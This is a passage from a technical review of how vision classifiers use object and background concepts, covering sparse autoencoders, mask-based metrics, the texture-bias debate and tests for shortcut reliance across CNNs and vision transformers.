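The first step produces a long list of activations, one per concept, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. The second step rebuilds the token's vector from the few that remain. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the rebuilt vector x̂ as close to x as possible. The list is longer than the vector by a chosen factor, which *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the "expansion factor", so each pattern can have its own entry instead of sharing one. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty that favours small activations.

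To estimate importance, the researchers used the same approximation as Dreyer and colleagues, except that they compared a concept's activation u with its median u′ over the dataset instead of with zero:

$$I(u) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

m is the score for the class minus the average score over all classes. Suppose a "reeds" concept has an activation of 4 in the heron photograph and a median of 0, and each unit adds 0.2 to m. Its importance is then 0.8, the estimated effect of setting it back to its usual level.

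The estimate seems good, at least for groups of concepts. Keeping only the top-ranked concepts and setting all others to their medians recovered 94.1% of the class score in the ImageNet classifier, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, averaged over lists of different lengths. Doing the same with single neurons recovered 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%.

An autoencoder trained on patch tokens gives an activation for every patch, so its concepts can be compared with a mask. However, to keep their calculations manageable, the researchers averaged each concept over all tokens before ranking it. The average measures how much a concept such as "reeds" matters in an image, but not where it was active.

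### Comparing a concept with a mask

Researchers can compare a concept's activation map with the object's mask in three common ways. Let a_p be the activation at position p, B the set of positions where a_p is above a threshold, and M the set of positions inside the mask.

**Overlap**, or intersection over union, is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

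**Pointing accuracy** is the share of images in which the strongest activation falls inside the mask.

**The inside-mask share** is the part of the total activation that falls inside the mask:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} a_p}{\sum_p a_p}$$

These measures can give very different results. Say the heron covers 40 of a ViT's 196 patches. A beak concept is active on four patches, all on the bird. Its inside-mask share is 1 and its strongest activation is a hit, but its overlap is only 4/40 = 0.10. A feather concept is uniformly active on 50 patches, 35 of them on the bird. Its share is 35/50 = 0.70 and its overlap is 35/55 = 0.64. Overlap is high only if the concept covers most of the object, so it penalises concepts that represent object parts. The inside-mask share fits the definition of an object-focused concept better.

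The share can also be combined with importance. In this illustration, which is not a published metric, a classifier's score for "heron" depends on three concepts.

| Concept | Importance | Inside-mask share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and neck | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Grey feathers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Reeds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.65 |

The importance-weighted object share is 0.65. Whether that is high depends on how much of the image the bird fills, because concepts active at random positions would have an expected share equal to the bird's share of the image. A value of 0.65 is more than three times the chance value for a bird that fills 20% of the frame, but slightly below it for one that fills 70%. Classifying each concept as object-focused or not, and then adding up the importance of the object-focused ones, gives a higher figure of 0.8, since feathers and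 beak both have object shares above 0.5. The 0.65 figure is lower because it takes into account the 40% of the feather activation that falls outside the bird.

CCI makes a related comparison, but with a heatmap for the whole prediction. Singla and Feizi had people judge each feature's location by eye, which is quicker than using masks. However, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images that activate a feature most strongly may not explain a concept that isn't confined to one place.

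### From colours to classes

A CNN has to build up its concepts gradually. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that ViTs don't form complex concepts in their first layer either, although attention could in principle let them. The study examined all 12 layers of four ViTs: one trained on labelled images, CLIP, DINOv2, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

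Dorszewski and colleagues named the concepts automatically with CLIP-Dissect. This tool ran 113,305 images through the network, used CLIP to compare the same images with 20,000 common English words, and gave each neuron the word that best matched the images that activated it most. The researchers kept only the neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

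In the first layer, colours were the largest category in all four models, but almost none remained in the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different words, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. In the first layer of the ViT trained on labels, 19 neurons shared the word "green". The concepts also differed somewhat depending on how the model was trained. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons were named after activities, such as golf or fishing, possibly because captions often mention what people are doing. In the masked autoencoder's middle layers, almost half were named after textures or materials.

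A ResNet-50 went through the same sequence, from colours to textures to objects. It had more neurons for textures in its middle layers, while the ViTs had more for objects and natural things.

Labels from CLIP are sometimes wrong. In a user study by the tool's developers, people judged that about 55–80% of its descriptions fit. However, human annotators found the same progression with a different kind of concept. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers described 6600 concepts from their sparse autoencoders, 200 per layer, based on the images and patches that activated them most. In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found that, in every layer, these concepts were easier to interpret than single neurons.

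Some early concepts depended on the patch grid. One responded to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner fell within a single patch. Others responded to curves at a particular angle, as some features in CNNs do, or to a fixed position regardless of the image's content. By the sixth layer, one concept responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Their concepts included the gap between two objects and the vanishing point of a scene.

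The researchers also traced how concepts build on one another. They measured a link from a concept u to a concept d in the next layer by multiplying the effect of u on d by the effect of d on the class score:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest concepts in the early layers responded to green. Concepts for round shapes came next, followed by one for round fruit and, in the tenth layer, one specific to Granny Smiths.

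These results are good evidence that CNNs and ViTs learn similar kinds of concepts in a similar order, but they contain almost no information about whether those concepts relate to objects or backgrounds. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted words by meaning, so "natural elements and organisms" would include both a heron and the reeds around it. Words for places don't always refer to background either, since "library" is an ImageNet class. The human annotators used the category "background" only for concepts that respond to everything except the main object. They put sky and ground under "object" because these are recognisable things, so the share of concepts in that category doesn't measure the share that are object-focused.

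In CLIP or DINOv2 (the two gave similar results), one concept in the narrow "background" category responded to the background at the bottom of the image. It was traced to two earlier concepts, one for the bottom of the image and one for objects. The network seems to have combined them to mark off the area around the object, whether that area was grass or tarmac. So at least some background concepts encode a position relative to the object rather than a kind of scenery.

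The same difficulty with names arises after fine-tuning. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the ViTs further on photographs of 200 bird species, the late layers had fewer different concepts. The share of neurons for colours rose, while the shares for places, activities and manufactured objects fell. The models may have dropped concepts for backgrounds that no longer helped, but the shares can't confirm this, because words for the usual backgrounds of birds (water, branches and sky) mostly belong to the same category as words for birds. That category grew slightly, and the words don't show which part of it grew.

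Newer methods for explaining CLIP often have the same gap. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, split CLIP's similarity between an image and a class name into contributions from up to several thousand phrases, such as "has feathers" or "made of metal". A learned matrix turns both the image vector and the class vector into lists of concept values, c_x and c_k, and the score is the sum of their products:

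$$\langle c_x, c_k\rangle = \sum_j c_x^{(j)}\, c_k^{(j)}$$

If "feathers" has a value of 0.6 for the image and 0.5 for the class "heron", it adds their product, 0.30, to the score. These products give the exact importance of each phrase in the new classifier, which differs somewhat from CLIP. On ImageNet, its combined accuracy on classes used in training and classes left out was 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP. The calculation starts from one vector for the whole image, so "feathers" would add the same amount whether the feathers were on the labelled bird or on a hat beside it.

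### Spurious concepts on and off the object

Concepts that mislead a classifier can be on the object as well as in the background. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had found a spurious feature. The researchers traced the prediction for one image of each class and picked out the misleading concept by hand. Five of the concepts would lie outside the object's mask: a bird feeder for "hummingbird", eucalyptus for "koala", a jet of water for "fireboat", houses or a river for "gondola", and a tennis court or player for "racket". The other two, graffiti for "freight car" and a label for "hard disc", are usually on the object.

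These concepts affected the output. The researchers removed each one and measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading feature. Average separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends this sort of test, treating each concept as a hypothesis to check by changing the model. The removal test confirms that graffiti affects the "freight car" score, although a mask would count the graffiti as object-focused, like the elephant skin on the cat.

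### Concepts that two models share

Two models can have the same categories of concept but differ in the concepts themselves. Kondapaneni and colleagues built a method, RSVC, to find out which concepts one model has and another lacks. They extract concepts from each model with the CRAFT procedure and run the same crops through both. They then train a linear model to predict the second model's concept amounts from the first model's activations:

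$$A_1\,W_{1\to 2} \approx U_2$$

A_1 holds the first model's activations, and U_2 holds the second model's concept amounts. The similarity for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual amounts. A value near 1 means the first model also encodes the concept, perhaps spread over several features. A value near 0 means it doesn't, at least not in a form a linear model can recover.

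A test of RSVC used an artificial concept, a pink square, and compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs. In one training set, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. In the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it gave no information about the species. The first network learned a concept for the square. That concept's similarity to the second network was about zero, while two other concepts tested had high similarity. RSVC can evidently detect a shortcut that one network has learned and another has not.

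Kondapaneni and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with a small ViT, and the small ViT with a large one, all trained on ImageNet. They also compared two ViTs with different pretraining on bird photographs. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets had more low-similarity concepts, but these were mostly unimportant. Some concepts had low similarity and high importance, meaning that one model relied on them while the other barely encoded them. However, Kondapaneni and colleagues concluded that most of the difference between models came from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, whose combined effect was large. This suggests that models differ mostly in how they encode shared patterns, and only occasionally in whether they encode a pattern at all.

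To link similarity to the models' answers, they replaced one column of a model's concept amounts with the other model's prediction of it, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. Replacing an unimportant concept changed nothing. Among important concepts, replacing those with lower similarity changed the class scores more and changed more of the final answers. This supports the idea that both similarity and importance matter. It supports the claim about medium concepts less strongly, because that claim is about their joint effect and the test replaced one concept at a time.

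One of the unshared concepts probably lay in the background. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had an important concept for hands lifting a barbell. Hands are not part of a barbell, so a mask would put this concept mostly in the background. The linear model trained on the small ViT's activations couldn't reproduce the concept. Its predictions were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. This doesn't show that the ViT relied less on the background, because gym equipment around a barbell is background too. Kondapaneni and colleagues identified their concepts by eye and did not compare them with masks, though the comparison is possible because each crop comes from a known place in the image.

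### The dispute over texture

The best-known claim about what CNNs learn is that they recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Geirhos and colleagues made this claim in 2019 after testing CNNs and people on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. CNNs mostly classified these images by texture, and people mostly by shape.

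*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) challenged both the test and the conclusion. It raised three problems with the images and the procedure. First, the added textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, such as the edges of chair parts. Second, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Third, the texture covered the background as well as the object. A CNN combines evidence from all positions, so if the object fills 30% of the image, the other 70% adds evidence only for the texture's class. Some of the apparent preference for texture may therefore have been a response to background pixels.

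A model can also prefer a cue when cues conflict without needing it in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid to break up local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of models classified 800 images in 16 broad categories. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

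| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
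| CLIP with a ViT encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The first claim is better supported than the second. In their own checks, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The images shown to ResNet-50 therefore lost far more shape than texture, which could explain much of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5%. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which natural photographs don't have.

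Comparisons between models in the same column don't have this problem. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but when local shape was disrupted, the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other, and about as much as the ViT. Training evidently matters a great deal, though some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the shuffling, which may have prepared the network for this particular test. The test also used mostly photographs that another ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the results provide little evidence about photographs that models get wrong.

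The features a network relies on also depend on the type of image it is trained on. ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Many classes in aerial images, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by a repeated pattern.

Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour change the whole image, so none of these tests separates the object from the background. A network that fails on a shuffled photograph of a cow may have relied on the outline of the horns or the line of a fence behind them. Applying the same changes only inside the object's mask, and separately only outside it, would show how much of each drop in accuracy comes from changing the object.

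## Whether a concept's location shows what the model relies on

The location where a concept activates does not reliably show what the classifier relies on. If a concept activates on the reeds around a heron, inferring that the classifier relies on the reeds assumes both that the network's response at a position is about the pixels at that position and that the network uses what it encodes there. Neither assumption holds reliably, and the same inference about the bird depends on both when the concept activates on the bird.

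### Object information outside the object

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested the first assumption on parts of the same object. They divided each bird or face into parts and averaged the vectors of the patches in each part. From each average, they trained a linear model to predict attributes such as bill shape or wing colour. If the vectors are local, the head should predict the head's attributes much better than the wing does. Their measure, part specificity, is this difference for a part g:

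$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \overline{\mathrm{mAP}}_{\text{matching parts}} - \overline{\mathrm{mAP}}_{\text{other parts}}$$

mAP (mean average precision) measures how well the linear model ranks images with an attribute above images without it, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A small difference might only mean that head and wing colours go together in real birds. Aniraj and colleagues therefore ran each network again with attention restricted so that information could not pass between parts. In that run, the wing can predict the head's attributes only if the two are correlated in real birds.

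| Model | Birds, free attention | Birds, restricted | Faces, free attention | Faces, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

When attention was unrestricted, features from the wrong part predicted an attribute almost as well as features from the right one. Restricting attention raised part specificity by a factor of 4 to 15 on faces, but only 1.2 to 3.7 on birds, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated. Some of the increase may have another cause, since the features in the restricted run appear to come from a CLS-type token for each part instead of averaged patches.

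Aniraj and colleagues tested location more directly, using chest X-rays. For each medical finding, they identified the part of the image whose vector predicted it most strongly, then checked whether that part overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, it did in 53% of cases with free attention and 62% with restricted attention. Any overlap counted, however small, so with free attention the most predictive part lay entirely outside the marked area in nearly half of cases.

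These experiments measure leakage within an object, but information also leaks from the object to the background. Vilas and colleagues found this when they decoded classes from a ViT's background patches.

Some background patches seem to store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large ViTs produce a few tokens with unusually large values, mostly at patches in uniform background areas. These tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, but more about the whole image. The researchers propose that the network reuses patches with little content of their own for other computations. When they trained networks with a few spare tokens, called registers, the unusual patch tokens disappeared. A concept that responds to such a patch token might appear to lie on an empty sky while encoding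 something about the whole scene.

Fel and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull* and found that some of the concepts that mattered for classification fire everywhere except on the object. They call these "elsewhere" concepts. For a heron in reeds, such a concept would cover the reeds, water and sky but not the bird. A segmentation mask would label it a background concept, yet the network must have located the bird to leave it out. If the concept depends on the heron, replacing the reeds with a car park should leave it mostly intact, while removing the bird should change it.

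### Background information on the object

The same exchange can carry evidence from the background to the object. Wang and Lu measured how long a background's effect stays at the background's own positions. They ran a network on a picture and on a matching picture with the background cue removed. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the background positions from the second run, inserted them into the first, and let the network finish. The share of the background's effect that this removes is

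$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

The denominator, Δ, is the cue's whole effect on the class score, as defined earlier, and z^{wd}_{l,c} is the score after the swap at layer l. In the earlier example, losing the reeds lowered the heron's score from 9.0 to 8.2. If a swap at an early layer gives 8.25, then W is 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.94, so nearly all of the reeds' effect still depends on the activations at their positions. If a swap at a late layer gives 8.9, W is 0.125. The reeds still influence the score, but replacing the activations at their positions now removes little of that influence.

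Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the scene and a second object can mislead the classifier. In 86% to 93% of the cases, W fell below a set threshold and stayed there for several layers. This typically happened 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

In a ViT, this may be partly because the CLS token, which the swap never touches, had already gathered the evidence. A ResNet-50 has no CLS token, so on Waterbirds, where the swap covers the background, the remaining effect must have moved to positions on or next to the bird. A late concept that a mask places on the bird could therefore carry evidence from the water. The experiment doesn't show how common this is in ordinary photographs, because Wang and Lu kept only cases in which the cue affected the score, and both datasets were built so that it would.

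### Detectors that depend on the background

A researcher who uses labelled examples to find a concept also has to check whether the detector itself relies on the background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) examined Net2Vec-style linear detectors, which learn to outline a concept from a network's activations. They trained detectors for 50 ImageNet classes and 20 classes from another dataset, using seven networks that included CNNs, transformers and object detectors. They then pasted the test objects onto ten types of background and measured how well each detector's output overlapped the object's mask.

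The table shows the change in overlap relative to the average over arbitrary backgrounds. The results are averages over the seven networks. These detectors are averages of many small ones, each trained on a single picture.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Engine room | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.5% | +6.9% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Horse | +7.0% | −10.1% | −17.4% | +1.9% |
| Red fox | +4.8% | −12.7% | −15.8% | −2.4% |
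| Wild boar | +4.6% | −8.3% | −11.1% | +0.1% |
| Street sign | +3.7% | −8.8% | −11.3% | −5.3% |
| Boat | +20.3% | −27.6% | −43.2% | −3.8% |

The detectors depend on the background, but the table doesn't show that they use it as evidence for the concept. Boats gained slightly more from fields than from water (18.5%), which suggests that plain backgrounds make an outline easier to find. Engine rooms, which are cluttered, lowered the overlap for nearly everything. The contrast between cats and horses indoors is better evidence of a learned association, because clutter alone should have harmed both.

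Schwalbe and colleagues single out animals on roads as a possible safety risk, but their results give this warning little support. The drop on roads was only 2.4% for foxes, and detectors for horses and wild boars did no worse there than elsewhere. The drops were larger for objects such as street signs, which are common on roads.

If a fox detector stops responding when the fox is on a road, the network may no longer represent the fox, or the detector may have relied on the grass in its example pictures. To find out where the dependence on background came from, Schwalbe and colleagues retrained the detectors on objects with random backgrounds. The new detectors did better on changed backgrounds and as well or nearly as well on the original pictures. Some of the bias must therefore have come from the example pictures rather than the network. Any drop that remains after such training may come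 from the network. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found lead to failures in the networks' own predictions.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when bad labels distort a concept. The models in question predict named concepts from a network's features, and they often learn them from stand-in labels, not verified ones. Let δ_k(x_n) be the error in the label of concept k for image n, and f_j(x_n) the value of feature j. Training on the stand-in labels gives the same solution as training on the true ones if

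$$\sum_n \delta_k(x_n)\, f_j(x_n) = 0$$

for every concept and feature. The labels can contain mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't vary with anything the network encodes. Suppose a labelling tool misses "webbed feet" as often as it wrongly reports them, regardless of the scene. Those errors roughly cancel. If it reports webbed feet whenever there is water, the errors line up with the network's water features, and the concept called "webbed feet" will partly encode water.

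### Fragmented concepts

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, but they can break a concept into pieces. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe activation maps with holes inside the object, and cases where the autoencoder assigns different concepts to neighbouring patches of one region. They trace the problem to the training objective, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would leave the total score unchanged, so training does not favour one concept covering a whole region over several covering scattered pieces of it.

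Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, encourages neighbouring patches to share concepts and uses a separate set of concepts for local detail. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 activations, using images in which every region has a label. For each labelled class, they found the concept that detected it best and divided that concept's score by the score of a linear model trained on the labels. For one common type of autoencoder, the ratio was 57.5% for the ordinary version and 65.4% for Spatial-SAE. However, Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, mainly in fine detail.

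The 57.5% means that even the best single concept fell well short of what the activations contained. This matters when researchers rank concepts by importance. Suppose an autoencoder splits the heron into four concepts that each add 0.1 to the score, while "reeds" stays whole and adds 0.2. The top-ranked concept is then in the background, although the bird contributes twice as much in total. Adding up the importance of all concepts on each side of the mask avoids this error, but listing only the top concepts doesn't. Removing just one of the four heron concepts would also have little effect, which could wrongly suggest that the network doesn't need the bird.

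### Whether the concepts account for the output

A clear picture of a concept is no guarantee that the explanation matches the network's calculation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a direct test. An explanation gives an amount for each concept and an importance for each class, so a reader should be able to multiply them, add the products and recover the class scores:

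$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k}$$

u_{i,k} is the amount of concept k for class i in the image, and α_{i,k} is its importance. After turning both sets of scores into probabilities, Kumar and Ahuja compute half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If the network gives "heron" 0.8 and "crane" 0.2 while the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.2.

They first checked the test with deliberately bad explanations. An explanation built from the network's own last layer had an error of 0, as it should. Replacing its importance values with random ones raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. An older test gave a perfect score even when the importance values were random, because it never used them.

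They then tested seven concept methods on a ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, at 0.195. CRAFT, the factorisation method described earlier, had an error of 0.878, about the same as random concepts. Even so, CRAFT's explanations matched the network's top answer on 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for random concepts.

CRAFT scores poorly partly because the test is strict. CRAFT finds a class's concepts using only images assigned to that class, but the test also uses those concepts to predict the class's score on other images. CRAFT's importance values also measure sensitivity and were not designed as weights in a sum. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether CRAFT finds the right concepts in images classified as "heron". It does show that CRAFT's concept lists can't explain why the network preferred "heron" to "crane", which depends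 on the scores of both classes. The test applies only to the last layer, so it can't assess concepts from earlier layers.

### Decoding is not use

Even a faithful detector for a background pattern would only show that the network encodes the pattern. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares a model trained on data with a shortcut to one trained without it. In the first model, the researchers used automatic concept discovery to find the visual patterns that carried the shortcut. These patterns predicted the label in the biased data but stopped being useful when the conditions changed. In the second model, the researchers could still separate the same patterns from others, and the patterns still formed coherent regions in the image.

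A model can therefore encode a shortcut clearly even if the shortcut was never useful to it. When the researchers restored the link between the shortcut and the label in the data, the patterns in this second model became predictive again. Whether a concept predicts the label evidently depends on the test pictures as well as on the model. To test for reliance, the researchers weakened the patterns and found that this changed what the predictions depended on.

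Testing concepts one at a time can also mislead because concepts occur together. If herons usually stand in reeds, a probe for reeds may succeed by detecting herons. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains beyond all the other concepts and the outcome. In a simplified example, a set of concepts that includes reeds, together with the class label, explains 60% of the variation in a layer, and the same set and label without reeds explain 59%. Reeds then account for about 1%, even if a separate probe detects them almost perfectly.

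ICON recovered the importance of concepts in simulated data more accurately than seven other methods. In skin-cancer models, it detected shortcuts that the researchers had inserted, while other methods gave false alarms. However, ICON measures what a layer contains, and a large share of a layer's variation may not affect the output. Controlling for the class label may also hide the strongest shortcuts. For example, if reeds appeared in every heron picture and nowhere else, they would explain nothing that the label doesn't already explain.

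### Finding bias concepts from the errors

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the model's mistakes to look for background reliance, without any labels for the background. They split the activations in the last layer before the class scores into non-negative concepts. For each misclassified image, they then change the activations in the direction that most improves the answer:

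$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

a holds the activations, L is the classification error and d is the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. For waterbirds that the model missed, they count how often the step switches a concept on. For landbirds that it called waterbirds, they count how often the step switches the concept off. The bias score is the average of the two net rates:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}})$$

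Suppose a "sea" concept is active in 20 of 100 missed waterbirds before the step and 80 after it, so E_FN is 0.6. If it is active in 45 of 50 wrongly labelled landbirds before the step and 20 after it, E_FP is 0.5. The score is then 0.55, which is the threshold Vitry and colleagues use.

The researchers checked whether concepts with high bias scores were located in the background. For each concept, they measured how much of the image patches that activated it most strongly was background, and counted the concept as background-aligned at 85% or more. Concepts with bias scores above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.39 with the actual background type, against 0.15 for other concepts. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 points. This is better evidence that the model relies on these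 concepts than their location or their correlation with the background.

Location and reliance agree well on Waterbirds, but that dataset was built to make the background misleading. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the model had to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut was gender. Much of the evidence for gender is on the person, so a search for background concepts would probably miss it. The concepts the method found on CelebA were only slightly more correlated with gender than the others (0.16 against 0.12). Suppressing them still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, so the model may have relied on something the gender label captures poorly.

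The method also assumes that shortcuts cause the errors. Vitry and colleagues expect a misclassified waterbird to activate the bird concepts already, so that only the background concept needs to be switched on. But if the bird has its head turned away, the "bill" concept may be inactive too. The method would then switch it on and could count a legitimate concept as a bias. On Waterbirds this seems to happen less often than the expected pattern, but it could be common if most errors concern the object rather than the background.

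### Checking a claim about a background concept

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on the "reeds" concept by removing the concept from the network's activations and checking whether the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja regard such deletion tests as unreliable. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may alter other concepts as well. It can also put the network in a state that no real image would produce, where its output means little. Taking the replacement values from a matching image without reeds, as Wang and Lu did, makes such a state less likely, though combining activations from two images may still produce an unusual one.

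Editing the pixels avoids directly changing the network's activations but can leave visible traces in the image. It also tests the reeds themselves rather than the concept named after them. The two checks are most useful together, because a disagreement between their results suggests what has gone wrong.

| Removing the background concept | Replacing the background pixels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
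| Changes the score | Changes the score | The model relies on the background, and the concept carries some of that evidence |
| Changes the score | Has little effect | The concept carries information about the object, as an "elsewhere" concept does |
| Has little effect | Changes the score | The evidence is in other concepts, or has moved to positions on the object |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | The model encodes the background but barely uses it |

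The size of the edited area also matters, because backgrounds often fill most of a picture and changing a larger area usually harms the classifier's predictions more, whatever the area shows. Making the same edit to a control region of equal size helps separate the two effects. Mencattini and colleagues used a similar control for a different question. They compared how well a patch's neighbours predicted its activation with how well the same number of random patches from the same image did.

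Suppose the reeds fill 30% of the heron picture, the bird fills 20%, and the rest is open water and sky. Painting over the reeds lowers the "heron" score by 0.8. If painting over an equally large area of water and sky lowers it by 0.6, only 0.2 of that drop is specific to the reeds. To compare the reeds with the bird, the researcher would paint over an area of reeds the same size as the bird. Inside the network, the equivalent control is to remove another concept that is about as active. In each case the researcher should also record the change in the runner-up's score, because the model picks whichever class scores higher.

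## Whether background reliance explains why CNNs and transformers make different errors

A CNN and a vision transformer can be equally accurate and still misclassify different photographs. Suppose each misclassifies 20 of the same 100 photographs, but only 12 of those photographs are the same for both, leaving each network with 8 separate errors. Background reliance explains these separate errors only if the networks differ in how much they rely on backgrounds, if that difference predicts which photographs each one gets wrong, and if changing a network's reliance changes those errors. For example, if the CNN makes its 8 separate errors because it relies more on backgrounds, placing the objects from those photographs on plain grey should correct most of the errors.

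In several studies, researchers have compared how much CNNs and transformers rely on backgrounds, with conflicting results. There is much less evidence on whether a difference in reliance predicts particular errors.

### Blanking out the object or the background

*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) compared four ViTs with four CNNs on ImageNet photographs annotated with a box around the labelled object. The study blanked out either everything outside the box, to remove the background, or everything inside it, to remove the object. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

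| Model | Full image | Background only | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 31.59 | 95.64 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44 | 28.10 | 93.91 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.57 | 33.69 | 96.18 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32 | 31.07 | 93.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00 | 18.69 | 89.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85 | 19.68 | 90.74 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.09 | 15.94 | 86.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.55 | 17.53 | 89.58 |

ViT-B/16 was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on backgrounds alone, but removing the background lowered its accuracy by only 3.58 points, compared with 8.31 for ResNet-50. The transformer therefore appears more dependent on backgrounds by the first measure but less dependent by the second. Xiao and colleagues had found the same reversal between two CNNs, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

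The actual losses are probably larger than 3.58 and 8.31 points. Ghiasi and colleagues call the figures "normalized", and for a second table, of top-1 accuracy, they explain that the last two columns are percentages of the full-image accuracy. That table lists ViT-B/16 at 92.37 for the full image and 93.70 without the background, so its actual accuracy without the background must be 0.937 × 92.37 = 86.6%, a loss of 5.8 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 12.6 points for ResNet-50. If the top-5 figures work the same way, the losses there are 4.3 and 10.1 points. Under either interpretation, the transformer loses less accuracy than the CNN.

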